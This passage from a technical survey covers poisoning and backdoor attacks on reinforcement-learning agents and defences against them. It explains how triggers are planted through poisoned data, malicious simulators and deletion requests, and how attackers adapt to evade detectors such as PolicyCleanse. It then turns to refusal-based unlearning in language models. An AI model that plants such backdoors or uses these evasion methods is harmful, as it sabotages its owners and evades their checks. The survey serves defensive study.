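Attacks during online training are either inner-loop or outer-loop. In an inner-loop attack, the attacker changes data as the agent collects it and can't see what will happen next. In an outer-loop attack, which *SleeperNets* (2024) introduced, the attacker sees whole episodes before changing the stored records. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which studies controllers for mobile-phone networks, classifies TrojDRL and BadRL as inner-loop attacks and SleeperNets and Q-Incept as outer-loop attacks.

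Researchers disagree about how much access an outer-loop attack needs. Rathbun and colleagues say it needs no more than an inner-loop attack. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, which shares three authors with their paper, argues that an outer-loop attack often requires malware with direct access to the training machine's memory. The later view is more convincing for a company that trains agents on its own computers. An intruder with that much access could often replace the finished network instead. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier attacks, calling their requirements highly impractical outside academic settings, and presents an attack that edits a trained agent's parameters directly, without any data.

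Publishing a poisoned data set is much easier. Developers already download offline data sets from strangers, and the attacks by Gong and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues don't require knowing which algorithm the victim will use. The difficulty is producing the trigger after deployment. In the robot tasks, the trigger is a set of particular values in the robot's own sensor readings, so an outsider would have to break into the robot or find a way to move it that produces them. A printed pattern or physical object avoids this problem, but it has to work from different angles and in different light.

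An attacker could also plausibly plant failures through a malicious simulator or pretrained model, because many developers use these without inspecting how they work. A simulator's supplier doesn't know the victim's task in advance, but Daze is designed to work without that knowledge. The supplier must still hide the code that adds triggers and random actions, which is easier in closed software because anyone can read the code of an open-source simulator.

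Failures in naturally occurring states are attractive to an attacker because they require no access after deployment. An attacker is unlikely to plant them with gradient alignment, which requires reading the agent's weights throughout training. Someone who controls the rewards in an offline data set could more simply use the minimal-change calculations, though these are less reliable for deep networks.

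None of the attacks described here comes from a documented incident. All were researchers' experiments, and the closest to ordinary use were laboratory trials on physical robots. This is only weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because a backdoored agent behaves normally until someone shows it the trigger, and an owner who then sees a robot crash may blame a faulty sensor or poor training.

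## Deletion requests used as an attack

An owner who carries out a deletion request changes the agent on someone else's instructions, so a hostile requester can damage the agent even if the owner does everything correctly. The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) separates attacks that rely only on a crafted request from attacks that require preparation. The two attacks on reinforcement-learning agents described here both require preparation. The attacker supplies an environment or some records, waits for the owner to train on them, and then asks for all or part of them to be removed.

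### Asking for the removal of a copy

*Data Duplication*, by Ye and colleagues, considers an attacker who wants an agent to fail in a victim's environment. The attacker can't request the removal of that environment, so they submit a copy and later ask the agent's owner to remove it. The attacker might be an insider with regular access to the original, or might upload the copy to a public library of simulators. Making the agent fail in the copy also makes it perform worse in the original, because the network responds to the two similarly.

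Exact copies are easy to recognise, so Ye and colleagues also tested altered copies. These have different transitions from the original, but the agent earns about the same total reward in them. The table shows the rewards of a deep Q-network in grid worlds.

| Removal | Reward in the copy | Reward in the victim's environment | Average reward in retained environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.42 | 53.55 | 53.91 |
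| Retraining without the copy | 52.05 | 51.53 | 52.45 |
| Decremental fine-tuning, exact copy | 41.38 | 42.21 | 52.72 |
| Decremental fine-tuning, altered copy | 43.62 | 47.55 | 53.66 |
| Environment poisoning, exact copy | 40.25 | 41.45 | 52.63 |
| Environment poisoning, altered copy | 42.14 | 48.67 | 53.51 |

Removing an exact copy lowered the reward in the victim's environment by 21% to 23%, and removing an altered copy lowered it by 9% to 11%. The average reward over the retained environments does not reveal this damage, since it fell further after harmless retraining than after any of the four damaging removals. When the owner removed two environments instead of one, the losses were similar, at about 20% for exact copies and 8% for altered ones.

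The evidence is weaker for DDPG, an algorithm that uses one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. Reward in the victim's environment fell 14% to 15% with exact copies and 5% to 6% with altered copies, but retraining alone lowered it 7%, so the altered copies may have done no damage themselves. Ye and colleagues also don't report how much the altered copies differed from the originals, so an owner can't tell how much resemblance is dangerous.

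The attacker can also use the request to discredit the owner. The retrained deep Q-network still earned 52.05 in the removed copy, and the attacker could present that score as proof that the owner ignored the request. Ye and colleagues attribute the score to what the agent learned from the victim's environment, which was still in the training data. But in another of their tests, an agent retrained without either environment earned 50.65 in the copy, so most of the score probably comes from general skill. An accused owner could cite that comparison in their defense.

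### Whether duplicate checks help

Ye and colleagues initially assume that an owner who detects a duplicate will refuse the request. For reinforcement learning, they propose detecting duplicates by cosine similarity, which Foley and colleagues applied to gradients, but they report no detection rate. They also tested duplicate detection in federated training of a digit classifier, where an attacker submitted copies of the shared model and then had them unlearned. The check caught exact copies, and accuracy stayed at 98%. With altered copies, accuracy fell to 43% even with the check, compared with 39% without it.

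Cosine similarity measures how similar two grid-world maps look. Suppose each map is a list of 100 squares, with 1 for an obstacle and 0 for a free square, and every map has 20 obstacles. Moving two obstacles gives a similarity of 18/20, or 0.9, while two unrelated maps share about four obstacles and score 0.2. An owner could catch lightly altered copies by flagging anything above 0.8. But moving one obstacle into the only gap in a wall gives 0.95, although the agent then needs a completely different route. The damage depends on how similarly the network treats the two maps, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

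Ye and colleagues also tested two countermeasures that don't refuse the request, assuming that the owner detects every duplicate. The owner either unlearns the victim's environment along with the copy, which is what the attacker wants, or drops the victim's environment from the training data and unlearns the copy. With a deep Q-network and either unlearning method, the reward in the victim's environment ended between 42.1 and 43.3, about as low as after removing an exact copy with no defence.

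Retraining gave better results. Under both countermeasures, the retrained deep Q-network earned a reward above 51 in the victim's environment. Retrained DDPG agents earned only 42.50 and 41.32. The published tables report these as losses of 21% to 23%, but they seem to use the deep Q-network's starting rewards as the baseline. Measured against DDPG's own starting reward of 48.48, the losses are 12% to 15%.

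### Deleting the records that keep a backdoor quiet

*UBA-ORL* describes an attack on offline agents in which deleting training data activates a backdoor. A contributor supplies two batches of trajectories that contain the same trigger. One batch pairs the trigger with harmful actions and the other with normal actions, and both look equally rewarding. The two batches counteract each other during training, so the trigger has little effect on the finished agent. The contributor then asks the owner to delete the harmless batch, after which the trigger causes the agent to take the harmful actions.

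Suppose ten records in a triggered state favour a harmful action and ten favour the normal one. An agent that imitates its data would choose the harmful action half the time. If the ten normal records were deleted, it would choose the harmful action every time. *UBA-ORL* treats this balance only as an intuition, because real offline algorithms don't weigh records so simply.

If the owner retrains from scratch after the deletion, they get the agent that the harmful batch would have produced on its own, so the backdoor is no stronger than one created by ordinary poisoning. The attacker benefits because the owner tested and approved the agent before the deletion.

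The experiments used two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2D, and three offline algorithms, TD3PlusBC, BCQ and IQL. The two batches made up 10% of the episodes in five of the six combinations and 15% in Hopper with BCQ. After each deletion, the researchers retrained the agent from scratch. They measured the relative drop, the percentage by which the trigger lowers the return when it appears for up to ten consecutive steps. Each pair in the table gives the values before and after deletion.

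| Robot and algorithm | Return without the trigger | Return with the trigger | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3PlusBC | 3,646 and 3,637 | 3,473 and 2,703 | 4.8% and 25.7% |
| Hopper, BCQ | 3,443 and 3,595 | 2,780 and 1,969 | 19.2% and 45.2% |
| Hopper, IQL | 3,600 and 2,825 | 2,664 and 1,715 | 26.0% and 39.3% |
| Walker2D, TD3PlusBC | 3,272 and 3,116 | 3,141 and 2,330 | 4.0% and 25.2% |
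| Walker2D, BCQ | 1,716 and 2,654 | 1,822 and 1,777 | −6.2% and 33.1% |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,712 and 1,438 | 1,494 and 974 | 12.7% and 32.3% |

The trigger lowered returns by 10.1% on average before the deletion, and the deletion raised that figure by 23.4 percentage points. The backdoor wasn't always hidden before the deletion. In Hopper with IQL, the trigger already lowered returns by 26.0%, which *UBA-ORL* counts as a failure for any auditor with a lower tolerance. An auditor who tolerated a drop of only 10% would also have rejected Hopper with BCQ and Walker2D with IQL.

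Those auditors would need to know the trigger, which real auditors normally don't. The trigger's frequency also mattered here. Before the deletion, showing it every 50 steps reduced the return of the Walker2D agent trained with IQL by 54.5%. With TD3PlusBC on the same schedule, the drop shrank from 34.6% before the deletion to 1.8% after it, the opposite of what the attacker wants.

### Was it the deletion?

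Removing any large batch of data might make an agent more fragile. To check this, the researchers deleted an equal number of randomly chosen clean trajectories and left both of the attacker's batches in place. Across the six combinations, the trigger reduced the return by an average of 336 before deletion, 200 after deleting clean data and 966 after deleting the harmless batch.

The control makes it much more likely that the attack depends on which records the owner deletes. The contrast is clear in five combinations but weaker in Hopper with IQL, where the drop was 787 after deleting clean data and 1,110 after the attacker's request. The control agents also came from separate training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. When the trigger appeared every ten or twenty steps, deleting clean data also caused sizeable drops, so the control is weaker evidence in those tests.

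Approximate unlearning didn't prevent the attack. *UBA-ORL* repeated three combinations with TrajDeleter instead of retraining, and the relative drop rose by 14.4 points for Hopper with TD3PlusBC, 20.7 for Hopper with BCQ and 35.7 for Walker2D with BCQ. These rises are 69% to 91% of those after retraining. The paper suggests that TrajDeleter leaves some influence of the harmless batch behind, which would mean that more thorough deletion helps this attacker more.

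### Why relative drops can mislead

The relative drop compares an agent's return with the trigger to its return without it, and the deletion changes both. Walker2D with BCQ has the table's largest rise in relative drop, at 39.2 points, but its return with the trigger fell only from 1,822 to 1,777. Nearly all of the rise comes from the agent doing better without the trigger.

The error can also go the other way. In Hopper with IQL, the relative drop rose by only 13.3 percentage points, the smallest rise of the six combinations, because the return without the trigger had also fallen, by 775. Measured against the original return of 3,600, the loss with the trigger doubled from 26.0% to 52.4%, though much of that was general damage that also appeared without the trigger. Using the original returns as the baseline for all six combinations gives an average rise of 21.5 percentage points, so the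 overall finding holds, but the combinations rank differently. An auditor should therefore ask for all four returns.

The effect sizes are uncertain for other reasons too. The TrajDeleter tests used the same settings as the main tests, but their relative drops before deletion differed by 3 to 6 points. The researchers also reproduced BAFFLE with the same trigger and at least twice as many harmful episodes, which caused an average drop of only 16.0%, compared with 33.5% after the deletions. More harmful records of much the same kind should not do less harm, so variation between training runs or differences in settings may explain part of the gap.

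### Safeguards for the deletion process

An owner should record who supplied each environment and trajectory, when it arrived, and which other submissions came from the same source. The records would show that a suspicious environment arrived after the one it resembles, or that a contributor wants to withdraw one batch and leave another in training. The owner can't use them to link two accounts that belong to the same attacker without verifying identities. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, mention checking hashes, short fingerprints of the data, to block requests to delete data that was never in the training set. That wouldn't stop either attack here, because the owner did train on the attacker's data. Nobody has tested record-keeping as a defence against these two attacks, but it doesn't restrict partial deletion, which already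 requires the owner to know which data each contributor supplied.

Deleting all of a contributor's data would remove the harmful batch along with the harmless one. *UBA-ORL* acknowledges that its attack cannot be carried out if the owner offers only this kind of deletion. No experiment has tested this, but it follows from how the attack works. Deleting all of a contributor's data would not help against the duplication attack, because the copy may be everything the attacker supplied.

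It is also the safeguard that conflicts most with partial deletion. The European Union's right to erasure does not require people to ask for everything at once, so an all-or-nothing policy could mean refusing a valid request. Owners can expect such requests, since the European Data Protection Board, in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data-protection rights. California is more flexible. Under section 7022 of title 11 of the California Code of Regulations, a business "may" let people delete selected portions of their personal information if it also offers a single option to delete all of it. For the many robot trajectories that contain no personal information, the contract with the contributor matters more.

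An owner can often avoid the conflict by deleting the records the contributor asked to have erased and keeping the rest of that contributor's records out of training until someone examines them. The contributor's right to erasure doesn't oblige the owner to train on the remaining records. The agent has less useful data to learn from, but an honest contributor loses nothing.

Screening for near-duplicates has worked poorly on altered copies in image classification and federated learning, and no detection rates have been reported for reinforcement learning. A match also shouldn't lead to automatic refusal, because two flats in the same building may be nearly identical and both owners' requests deserve consideration. A better response is to retrain without the requested environment but keep its near-duplicate in the data. With a deep Q-network, this reduced the reward in the victim's environment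 by only 4%.

Jasiorski and colleagues propose a related fix for image classifiers, in which the owner replaces each deleted record with a similar one held in reserve. They report that its effectiveness varies. If the replacement is similar enough, it also restores much of what the requester wanted removed.

For a request like the one in *UBA-ORL*, the owner should compare the records to be deleted with those that would remain, looking for an unusual pattern that appears in both but leads to different actions. Inspecting only the records to be deleted may reveal nothing. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), for example, describes an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker asks to delete only unaltered records.

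Testing the agent before and after each deletion is the most broadly useful safeguard, because it can reveal damage without anyone having to recognise the attacker. Measuring the return in every retained environment would have exposed the duplication attack. A backdoor is harder to find without the trigger, but in *UBA-ORL* the deleted records contain it. An owner who keeps those records until the audit ends can run the old and new agents on the deleted states and compare their actions. If the actions differ much more than they do after deleting an equal amount of clean data, the owner should investigate. *UBA-ORL* leaves testing before and after each deletion to future work, and nobody has reported trying this comparison.

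The owner should first plant a backdoor in some agents and confirm that the test finds it. *Deletion You Can Check* recommends such controls for language models.

The owner needs to compare each new agent with the original as well as with the previous version. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes an attack on image classifiers that builds a backdoor over a series of requests. If each deletion lowers the agent's return by 3% and the owner accepts losses of up to 5% from the previous version, ten deletions will all pass and leave the agent with 74% of its original return.

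The tests should cover more than what the request names. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on language models that needs no earlier access to the training data and harms knowledge that no request mentioned. Testing leaves the right to partial deletion intact as long as the owner still deletes the requested records after a bad result. The owner can keep the new agent out of service until it passes.

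## Protecting the training data and repairing the agent

A failure confined to one context barely changes an agent's average return. If 1% of episodes contain the target context and the agent loses its entire return in them, the average falls by 1%, assuming all episodes would otherwise have equal returns. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while an agent runs, reports an average Breakout score of 445.3 over 1,000 rounds, with a spread of 125.2. If that spread is the standard deviation between rounds, the average has a standard error of 4.0, nearly as large as the 1% drop of 4.5 points that the owner would need to detect.

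Checking individual episodes reveals more, because about ten of 1,000 test episodes would score zero, which is easy to notice if a clean agent never scores zero. But a tester who runs only 100 episodes has a 37% chance of missing the target context, and a trigger that never appears during testing doesn't affect the scores. A defender therefore can't rely on a final test and has to start with the training data.

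### Controlling and screening the data

Most suppliers need to add records but not edit them, so the owner can give them append-only access. The owner can also compute a hash of each record on arrival, store the hash where the training system can't overwrite it, and check the record against it before training. *dataRLsec* (Pandian, 2026) proposes combining hash checks with robust offline training, partly because of the risk of falsified medical data.

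*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes edits to stored transitions from tampering during collection, where one false step can alter the rest of the trajectory. Hashes help only with edits to stored transitions, because they show whether a record has changed since it arrived, not whether it was accurate to begin with.

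To screen out records that were already false when they arrived, the owner needs some data known to be good. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to tell a small vetted set of trajectories from the rest, then uses its output to weight each trajectory when the agent learns to imitate the data. In the usual form of this technique, if the classifier gives a trajectory probability c of being vetted, its weight is c/(1 − c). A trajectory with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

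Defenders can use the method without knowing how the attacker altered the data, but it depends heavily on the vetted set. If that set contains no night driving, accurate records of night driving will look suspicious and the agent will learn less from them. Poisoned trajectories that closely resemble the vetted ones will keep most of their weight.

### Choosing a policy when rewards may be false

Some false rewards will get past any screen. The owner can prepare for them by choosing the policy that guarantees the highest true return whatever the attacker did. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic's *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as a study of robustness to altered rewards.

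The best policy depends on what the owner assumes about the attacker. In the earlier example, altered rewards in state T made "left" look worth 0.65 and "right" 0.55. If the owner assumes only that no reward changed by more than 0.4, the worst cases are 0.25 for "left" and 0.15 for "right". "Left" still has the higher worst case, so this assumption doesn't help.

Now suppose the owner knows that the attacker makes the smallest Euclidean change that puts "left" ahead by 0.1. This attacker lowers one reward by some amount x and raises the other by the same amount. The true rewards were therefore 0.55 + x for "right" and 0.65 − x for "left", where x is zero or more. An agent that goes right with probability p has a true expected reward of:

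0.65 − 0.1p + (2p − 1)x

If p is below 0.5, a large x can make the agent's average reward very low. If p is exactly 0.5, x has no effect and the agent always averages 0.60. If p is higher, the worst case is x = 0, which gives less than 0.60. The safest policy is therefore to choose between the two actions with equal probability. With the true rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, this policy averages 0.60, compared with 0.2 for an agent that trusts the altered data. If nobody had altered the rewards, the owner would lose 0.05 in average reward by using it.

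The guarantee holds only if the attacker makes the kind of change the owner expected, so an attacker who knows about this defence can defeat it by making a different one. If the attacker raises only the reward for "left" to 1.1, the owner will calculate a guaranteed reward of 1.05 for choosing at random, which really earns 0.60.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Wu and colleagues' method, COPA, assumes only a limit on how many trajectories the attacker alters, and allows any change within them. It trains an offline agent in three steps:

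1. A hash of each trajectory assigns it to one of several groups. The hash depends on that trajectory alone, so changing one trajectory never moves another.
2. The owner trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In every state, the policies vote and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

The attack size K is the number of trajectories added or removed, so replacing one counts as two. An attack of size K can affect at most K groups, and so at most K votes. Each of those votes can move from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 2. If the lead is more than 2K, the attack can't change the action. For example, a vote of 34 to 16 gives a lead of 18, so no attack of size 8, such as replacing four trajectories, can change the action.

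Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies can withstand an attack of size 25 at most, however much data the owner has. That is too little protection against the backdoor attacks that alter 5% or 10% of a data set. If an attacker replaced 100 of 2,000 trajectories, the false ones would probably end up in more than 40 of the 50 groups.

Rare contexts are a particular weakness. If only 20 trajectories pass through a context, about 33 of the 50 policies will have trained on none of them. Their votes there may be little better than guesses, so an attacker looking for a narrow lead would do well to start there. Wu and colleagues try to widen narrow leads by adding up the votes from several recent states. This helped in Freeway, a road-crossing game in which the right move seldom changes from one moment to the next. In Breakout and a highway task, voting on the current state alone usually worked better.

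The owner can also use the votes after deployment. When an action wins narrowly in some state, a few altered trajectories could have decided the result, so the owner could have the agent stop or ask for help there. This would work even in states that nobody tested in advance.

### A certificate for the return

Liu and colleagues limit how much the agent can learn from any one trajectory. Their method uses differential privacy, a property of randomised procedures whose results change very little when one record changes. To protect against altered trajectories, each round of training works as follows:

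1. The program picks some trajectories at random.
2. It calculates how far each one would move the network's weights, and shrinks any movement that exceeds a fixed limit.
3. It averages the movements, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the network.

Step 2 keeps each trajectory's effect small, and the noise hides most of what remains. Altering up to r trajectories can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. More noise makes ε smaller, and a larger r makes it bigger. If returns lie between 0 and b, this leads to a guarantee:

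average return after poisoning ≥ e^−ε × (average return on clean data − b × δ)

The guarantee follows because the average return equals the sum, over all possible returns, of the probability that the agent exceeds each one. If none of these probabilities can fall by much, neither can the average. For example, with a clean return of 87, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the agent will average at least 0.607 × 86.9, or about 52.7.

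Liu and colleagues calculated their reported certificates with a related formula that gives a tighter bound. They trained 50 agents for each setting and tested each one ten times to estimate the clean return. The table shows their results for Half-Cheetah with 2,000 trajectories, where agents trained on clean data with this method had an average return of 87.0.

| Trajectories altered | Guaranteed return | Measured with random rewards | Measured with reversed rewards |
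|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.76 | 79.73 | 68.49 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.17 | 75.94 | 60.97 |

According to the first row, an attacker can do anything to 200 trajectories and the agents will still average at least 48.76, or 56% of their clean return. The method allows a 0.1% chance that this estimate is wrong. It also lowers returns when there is no attack. Agents trained without noise averaged 96.47, about 11% more than those trained with it.

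The measured returns are well above the guaranteed ones, but this doesn't show that the guaranteed returns are too low, because both attacks altered only rewards and neither was designed to defeat this defence. An owner planning for the worst case should use the guaranteed return of 48.76.

The certificate doesn't rule out targeted failures, because it covers the average over many episodes and training runs. An agent that failed completely in 1% of episodes would still average about 86, far above the guaranteed minimum. Calculating the certificate also requires the return on clean data, which an owner who already suspects tampering can't measure. The certificate is better suited to showing how well a training procedure would withstand future tampering.

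Liu and colleagues also certify individual actions, which is more useful here. Their 50 agents vote on the action in each state, and the method calculates how many trajectories an attacker could alter without changing the winning action. The next table compares this method with COPA for agents based on deep Q-networks.

| Game and training method | Return on clean data | Altered trajectories tolerated in an average state |
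|---|---|---|
| Freeway, ordinary training | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout, ordinary training | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

In Freeway, the noise method tolerates almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA for about the same return. In Breakout, the two methods tolerate nearly the same number at similar returns, about 7.6 on average, which is only 0.2% of the data set. Protection also varies widely between Breakout states, with the best-protected one tolerating 99 altered trajectories at the same noise level, so a targeted attacker can choose a weak state. More noise roughly doubles the average tolerance but reduces the agent's return to 30% below that of ordinary training.

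Liu and colleagues' most striking comparison, with COPA in Freeway, needs caution. They report that their method guarantees at least half the clean return with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But 0.008% of their 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the COPA figure is either wrong or based on a different data set. COPA also certifies the return for only the first 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps, because it has to search every course an episode could take.

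### Searching for a trigger with a hostile opponent

Many owners receive a trained agent and have no control over its data, so they have to search the agent itself for planted failures. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) is designed to do this in two-player games where an opponent's moves trigger the backdoor. The owner needs access to the environment and the agent's rewards, but not to its network or training data.

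PolicyCleanse relies on the fact that once a backdoor is active, the agent's accumulated reward drops noticeably after some steps, even if the opponent then stands still. It trains an opponent to cause this drop while keeping the suspect agent's policy fixed. In the first phase, which lasts 10 or 40 steps depending on the game, the opponent moves freely and earns a reward whenever the suspect loses one. In the second phase, the opponent stands still for 50 steps. It gets a large bonus if the suspect then falls over or, for four-legged "ant" robots, loses far more reward than it normally does against an inactive opponent.

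Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of robot and game. PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly when it searched from several random starting conditions. A single search was much less reliable, finding a trigger in as few as 11.6% of attempts for ant robots and 36.6% for humanoid robots, although it never found one in a clean agent.

The researchers say that three starting conditions are enough, but three may be too few at the lowest success rates. If each search succeeds 11.6% of the time and the searches are independent, three searches will find the trigger only 31% of the time, and the owner needs 38 to reach 99%. The low rates may come from weaker backdoors that make the agent stand still or move at random. An owner who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect should still run dozens of searches, each taking about six hours on the graphics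 card that Guo and colleagues used.

After finding a trigger, PolicyCleanse repairs the agent by unlearning the planted behaviour:

1. It collects trajectories in which the trigger made the agent fail.
2. It replaces each bad action with the one that leads to the highest return from that state, which it finds by trial and error in the environment. A clean agent can supply these actions instead, if the owner has one.
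3. It trains the agent to imitate a mixture of the corrected trajectories and its own normal ones.

The normal trajectories are meant to preserve the agent's existing skills. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired with an earlier fine-tuning method. These win rates come from games against an opponent that uses the trigger, so the owner should also test the repaired agent against ordinary opponents.

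*PolicyCleanse* also describes an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the backdoor to cause milder failures, until the search no longer finds it. The attacker evaded detection in all four games, but the attack became more than 19.6% less effective and the agent took 14% to 59% longer to fail. In three games, the triggered agent did almost as well as a clean one. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers would have little reason to do this. Their conclusion is convincing for those three games, but in the fourth an attacker could still do useful damage without detection.

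### BIRD's search and partial reset

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searches for a wider range of triggers, including patterns added to the agent's observations. It requires a clean environment and the agent's value estimates as well as its policy. The false rewards used in most backdoor attacks make the agent expect a high return when it sees the trigger. BIRD therefore searches for a change to the observations that raises the agent's expected return, then measures the return it actually earns when it sees that change.

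A backdoored agent expects more and earns much less. For a clean agent, the change should help or make little difference. To avoid finding meaningless noise, the search favours small, solid patches, and it can let the patch vary from state to state. BIRD then computes:

score = (return with the patch − return without it) / largest possible difference in return

BIRD reports a backdoor if the score is −0.9 or lower. Suppose returns range from 0 to 500 and an agent normally earns 480. If the patch reduces this to 20, the score is −0.92 and BIRD reports a backdoor. If the patch only halves the return, the score is −0.48 and the agent passes. At this threshold, BIRD could miss backdoors like BAFFLE's, which typically reduce the agent's performance by about half to two thirds. An owner with some clean agents for comparison could choose a less extreme threshold.

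Chen and colleagues report nearly perfect detection at −0.9 in tests across ten environments and three attacks. They also report that BIRD withstood two attacks adapted to it. But those results don't cover backdoors planted without false rewards. Daze, the malicious-simulator attack, doesn't make triggered states look unusually valuable, so BIRD's search would probably miss its trigger, though nobody has reported testing this.

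To repair the agent, Chen and colleagues first tried retraining it with the recovered patch and true rewards. The agent learned to ignore that patch but often still responded to the real trigger, which looked slightly different, and its normal performance often fell. Because the patch and the trigger activate many of the same neurons, their method, BIRD, resets those neurons to new starting values. This breaks the link between the trigger and the planted action even if the recovered patch isn't exact. BIRD then retrains the network with extra loss terms that protect the agent's return in the clean environment.

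*BehaviorGuard* reports a separate test of BIRD, in which the repaired agents kept most of their normal performance. In Breakout, they averaged 404 and 478 under the two test conditions, with and without poisoning, compared with 445 for the original agent. They scored within 2% of the original in Seaquest but 10% to 13% lower in Space Invaders. In five multi-agent tasks, their win rates were 1.5 to 7.5 points lower. *BehaviorGuard* presents a competing defence, so its authors had no incentive to make BIRD look good.

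### Combining the defences

The defences make different assumptions, so an attacker who gets past one may still fail against another.

| Defence | Main assumption | Attack that adapts to it | Cost in normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash checks | Records were accurate on arrival | Supply false records from the start | None |
| Weighting by resemblance to vetted data | The vetted set covers the whole task | Imitate the vetted data | Weaker learning from rare, accurate records |
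| Worst-case choice of policy | The owner knows how the attacker alters rewards | Alter them in another way | 0.05 out of 0.65 in the example |
| COPA | A limited number of altered trajectories | Exceed the limit, or pick a state with a narrow lead | 15% to 18% in Liu and colleagues' tests |
| Training with noise | A limited number of altered trajectories or transitions | The same | 10% to 17% at moderate noise levels |
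| PolicyCleanse | The opponent's moves are the trigger | Fail more gently, which avoided detection in all four games | None from the search; the repair needs its own test |
| BIRD | The agent expects high returns when triggered | Withstood two; a backdoor without false rewards is untested | Up to 13% in *BehaviorGuard*'s Atari tests |

Access controls and hashes are the obvious first step for an owner with an offline data set because they don't affect what the agent learns. COPA and training with noise are worth their drawbacks mainly when a wrong action in a single state could be dangerous. An owner who buys a finished agent should run PolicyCleanse or BIRD, depending on how an attacker could deliver the trigger.

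None of these searches is designed to find a failure in a naturally occurring state, because such a failure has no trigger to recover. To find these failures, the owner can start test episodes in rare or dangerous states, or compare the agent with others trained on separate parts of the data and examine the states where they disagree. Defences that run during deployment may also help, since they can respond to untested situations. *BehaviorGuard* checks for signs that a trigger has become active, and *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible futures.

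Repairing the agent doesn't remove the poisoned records from the buffer, and further training on them can plant the same failure again. The owner should trace and remove the records that contain the trigger, along with any other doubtful records from the same supplier, then run the search again on the repaired agent. If the source of the failure remains unknown, retraining on vetted data is safer than relying on the repair.

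## Targeted forgetting in language models trained with rewards

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the model's answer is the action, and the reward comes from a person, a fixed rule or a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer). In the simplest setup, the episode ends after one answer. There is no next state, so a false reward can't spread backwards through Q-values as it did from T to U, but it can still affect similar prompts through the language model's shared weights.

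### Teaching a model to refuse

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, train a model to refuse questions about a chosen subject, such as the novelist Stephen King, while it continues to answer questions about other people. Their method has two stages:

1. The owner fine-tunes the model on questions about King paired with refusals, such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King".
2. The model answers more questions about King, along with a "boundary set" of similar questions about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling. Reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that earn high rewards.

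A fixed rule sets the rewards in the second stage:

| Question about | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| King | A refusal that names him | 1 |
| King | A refusal that doesn't name him | 0.5 |
| King | A correct answer that names him | 0.5 |
| Rowling | An answer close to the original model's | 1 |
| Rowling | Any other answer that isn't a refusal | 0.5 |
| Rowling | A refusal | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues reward the model for using the subject's name so that it learns which subject to refuse, but a correct answer can then earn as much as a plain refusal. The rule also identifies refusals by phrases such as "don't know", so "I don't know much about Stephen King, but he wrote *Carrie*" would earn the full reward. They report that the rule matched human judgement in over 95% of sampled cases. Training can still favour the answers it misjudges, so an owner should read some of the highest-scoring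 ones.

The first stage is needed because the second can only strengthen refusals the model already produces. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms they tested, the model gives several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 get scores of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so training makes the first more likely. If all four earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In their tests, skipping the first stage left most of the target knowledge accessible.

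### Why the nearby questions matter

If the second stage used only questions about King, a model could earn the full reward by refusing everything. Adding questions about cooking would not help much, because the model could still refuse every question about a writer. The questions about Rowling differ from those about King mainly in the name and the facts, so the model has to use these to decide whether to refuse.

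Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a benchmark about famous people. In the next table, the forget score measures how closely the model's answers about the target match the correct ones, so lower is better. The retained score measures the same for closely related subjects, where higher is better. Naturalness is an automated rating of how readable, helpful and truthful the answers about the target are. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes unwanted answers less likely, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it.

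| Method | Forget score | Naturalness | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting from the original | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++, another algorithm | 22.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 |
| RULE with GRPO, but unrelated boundary questions | 19.9 | 25.4 | 23.6 |

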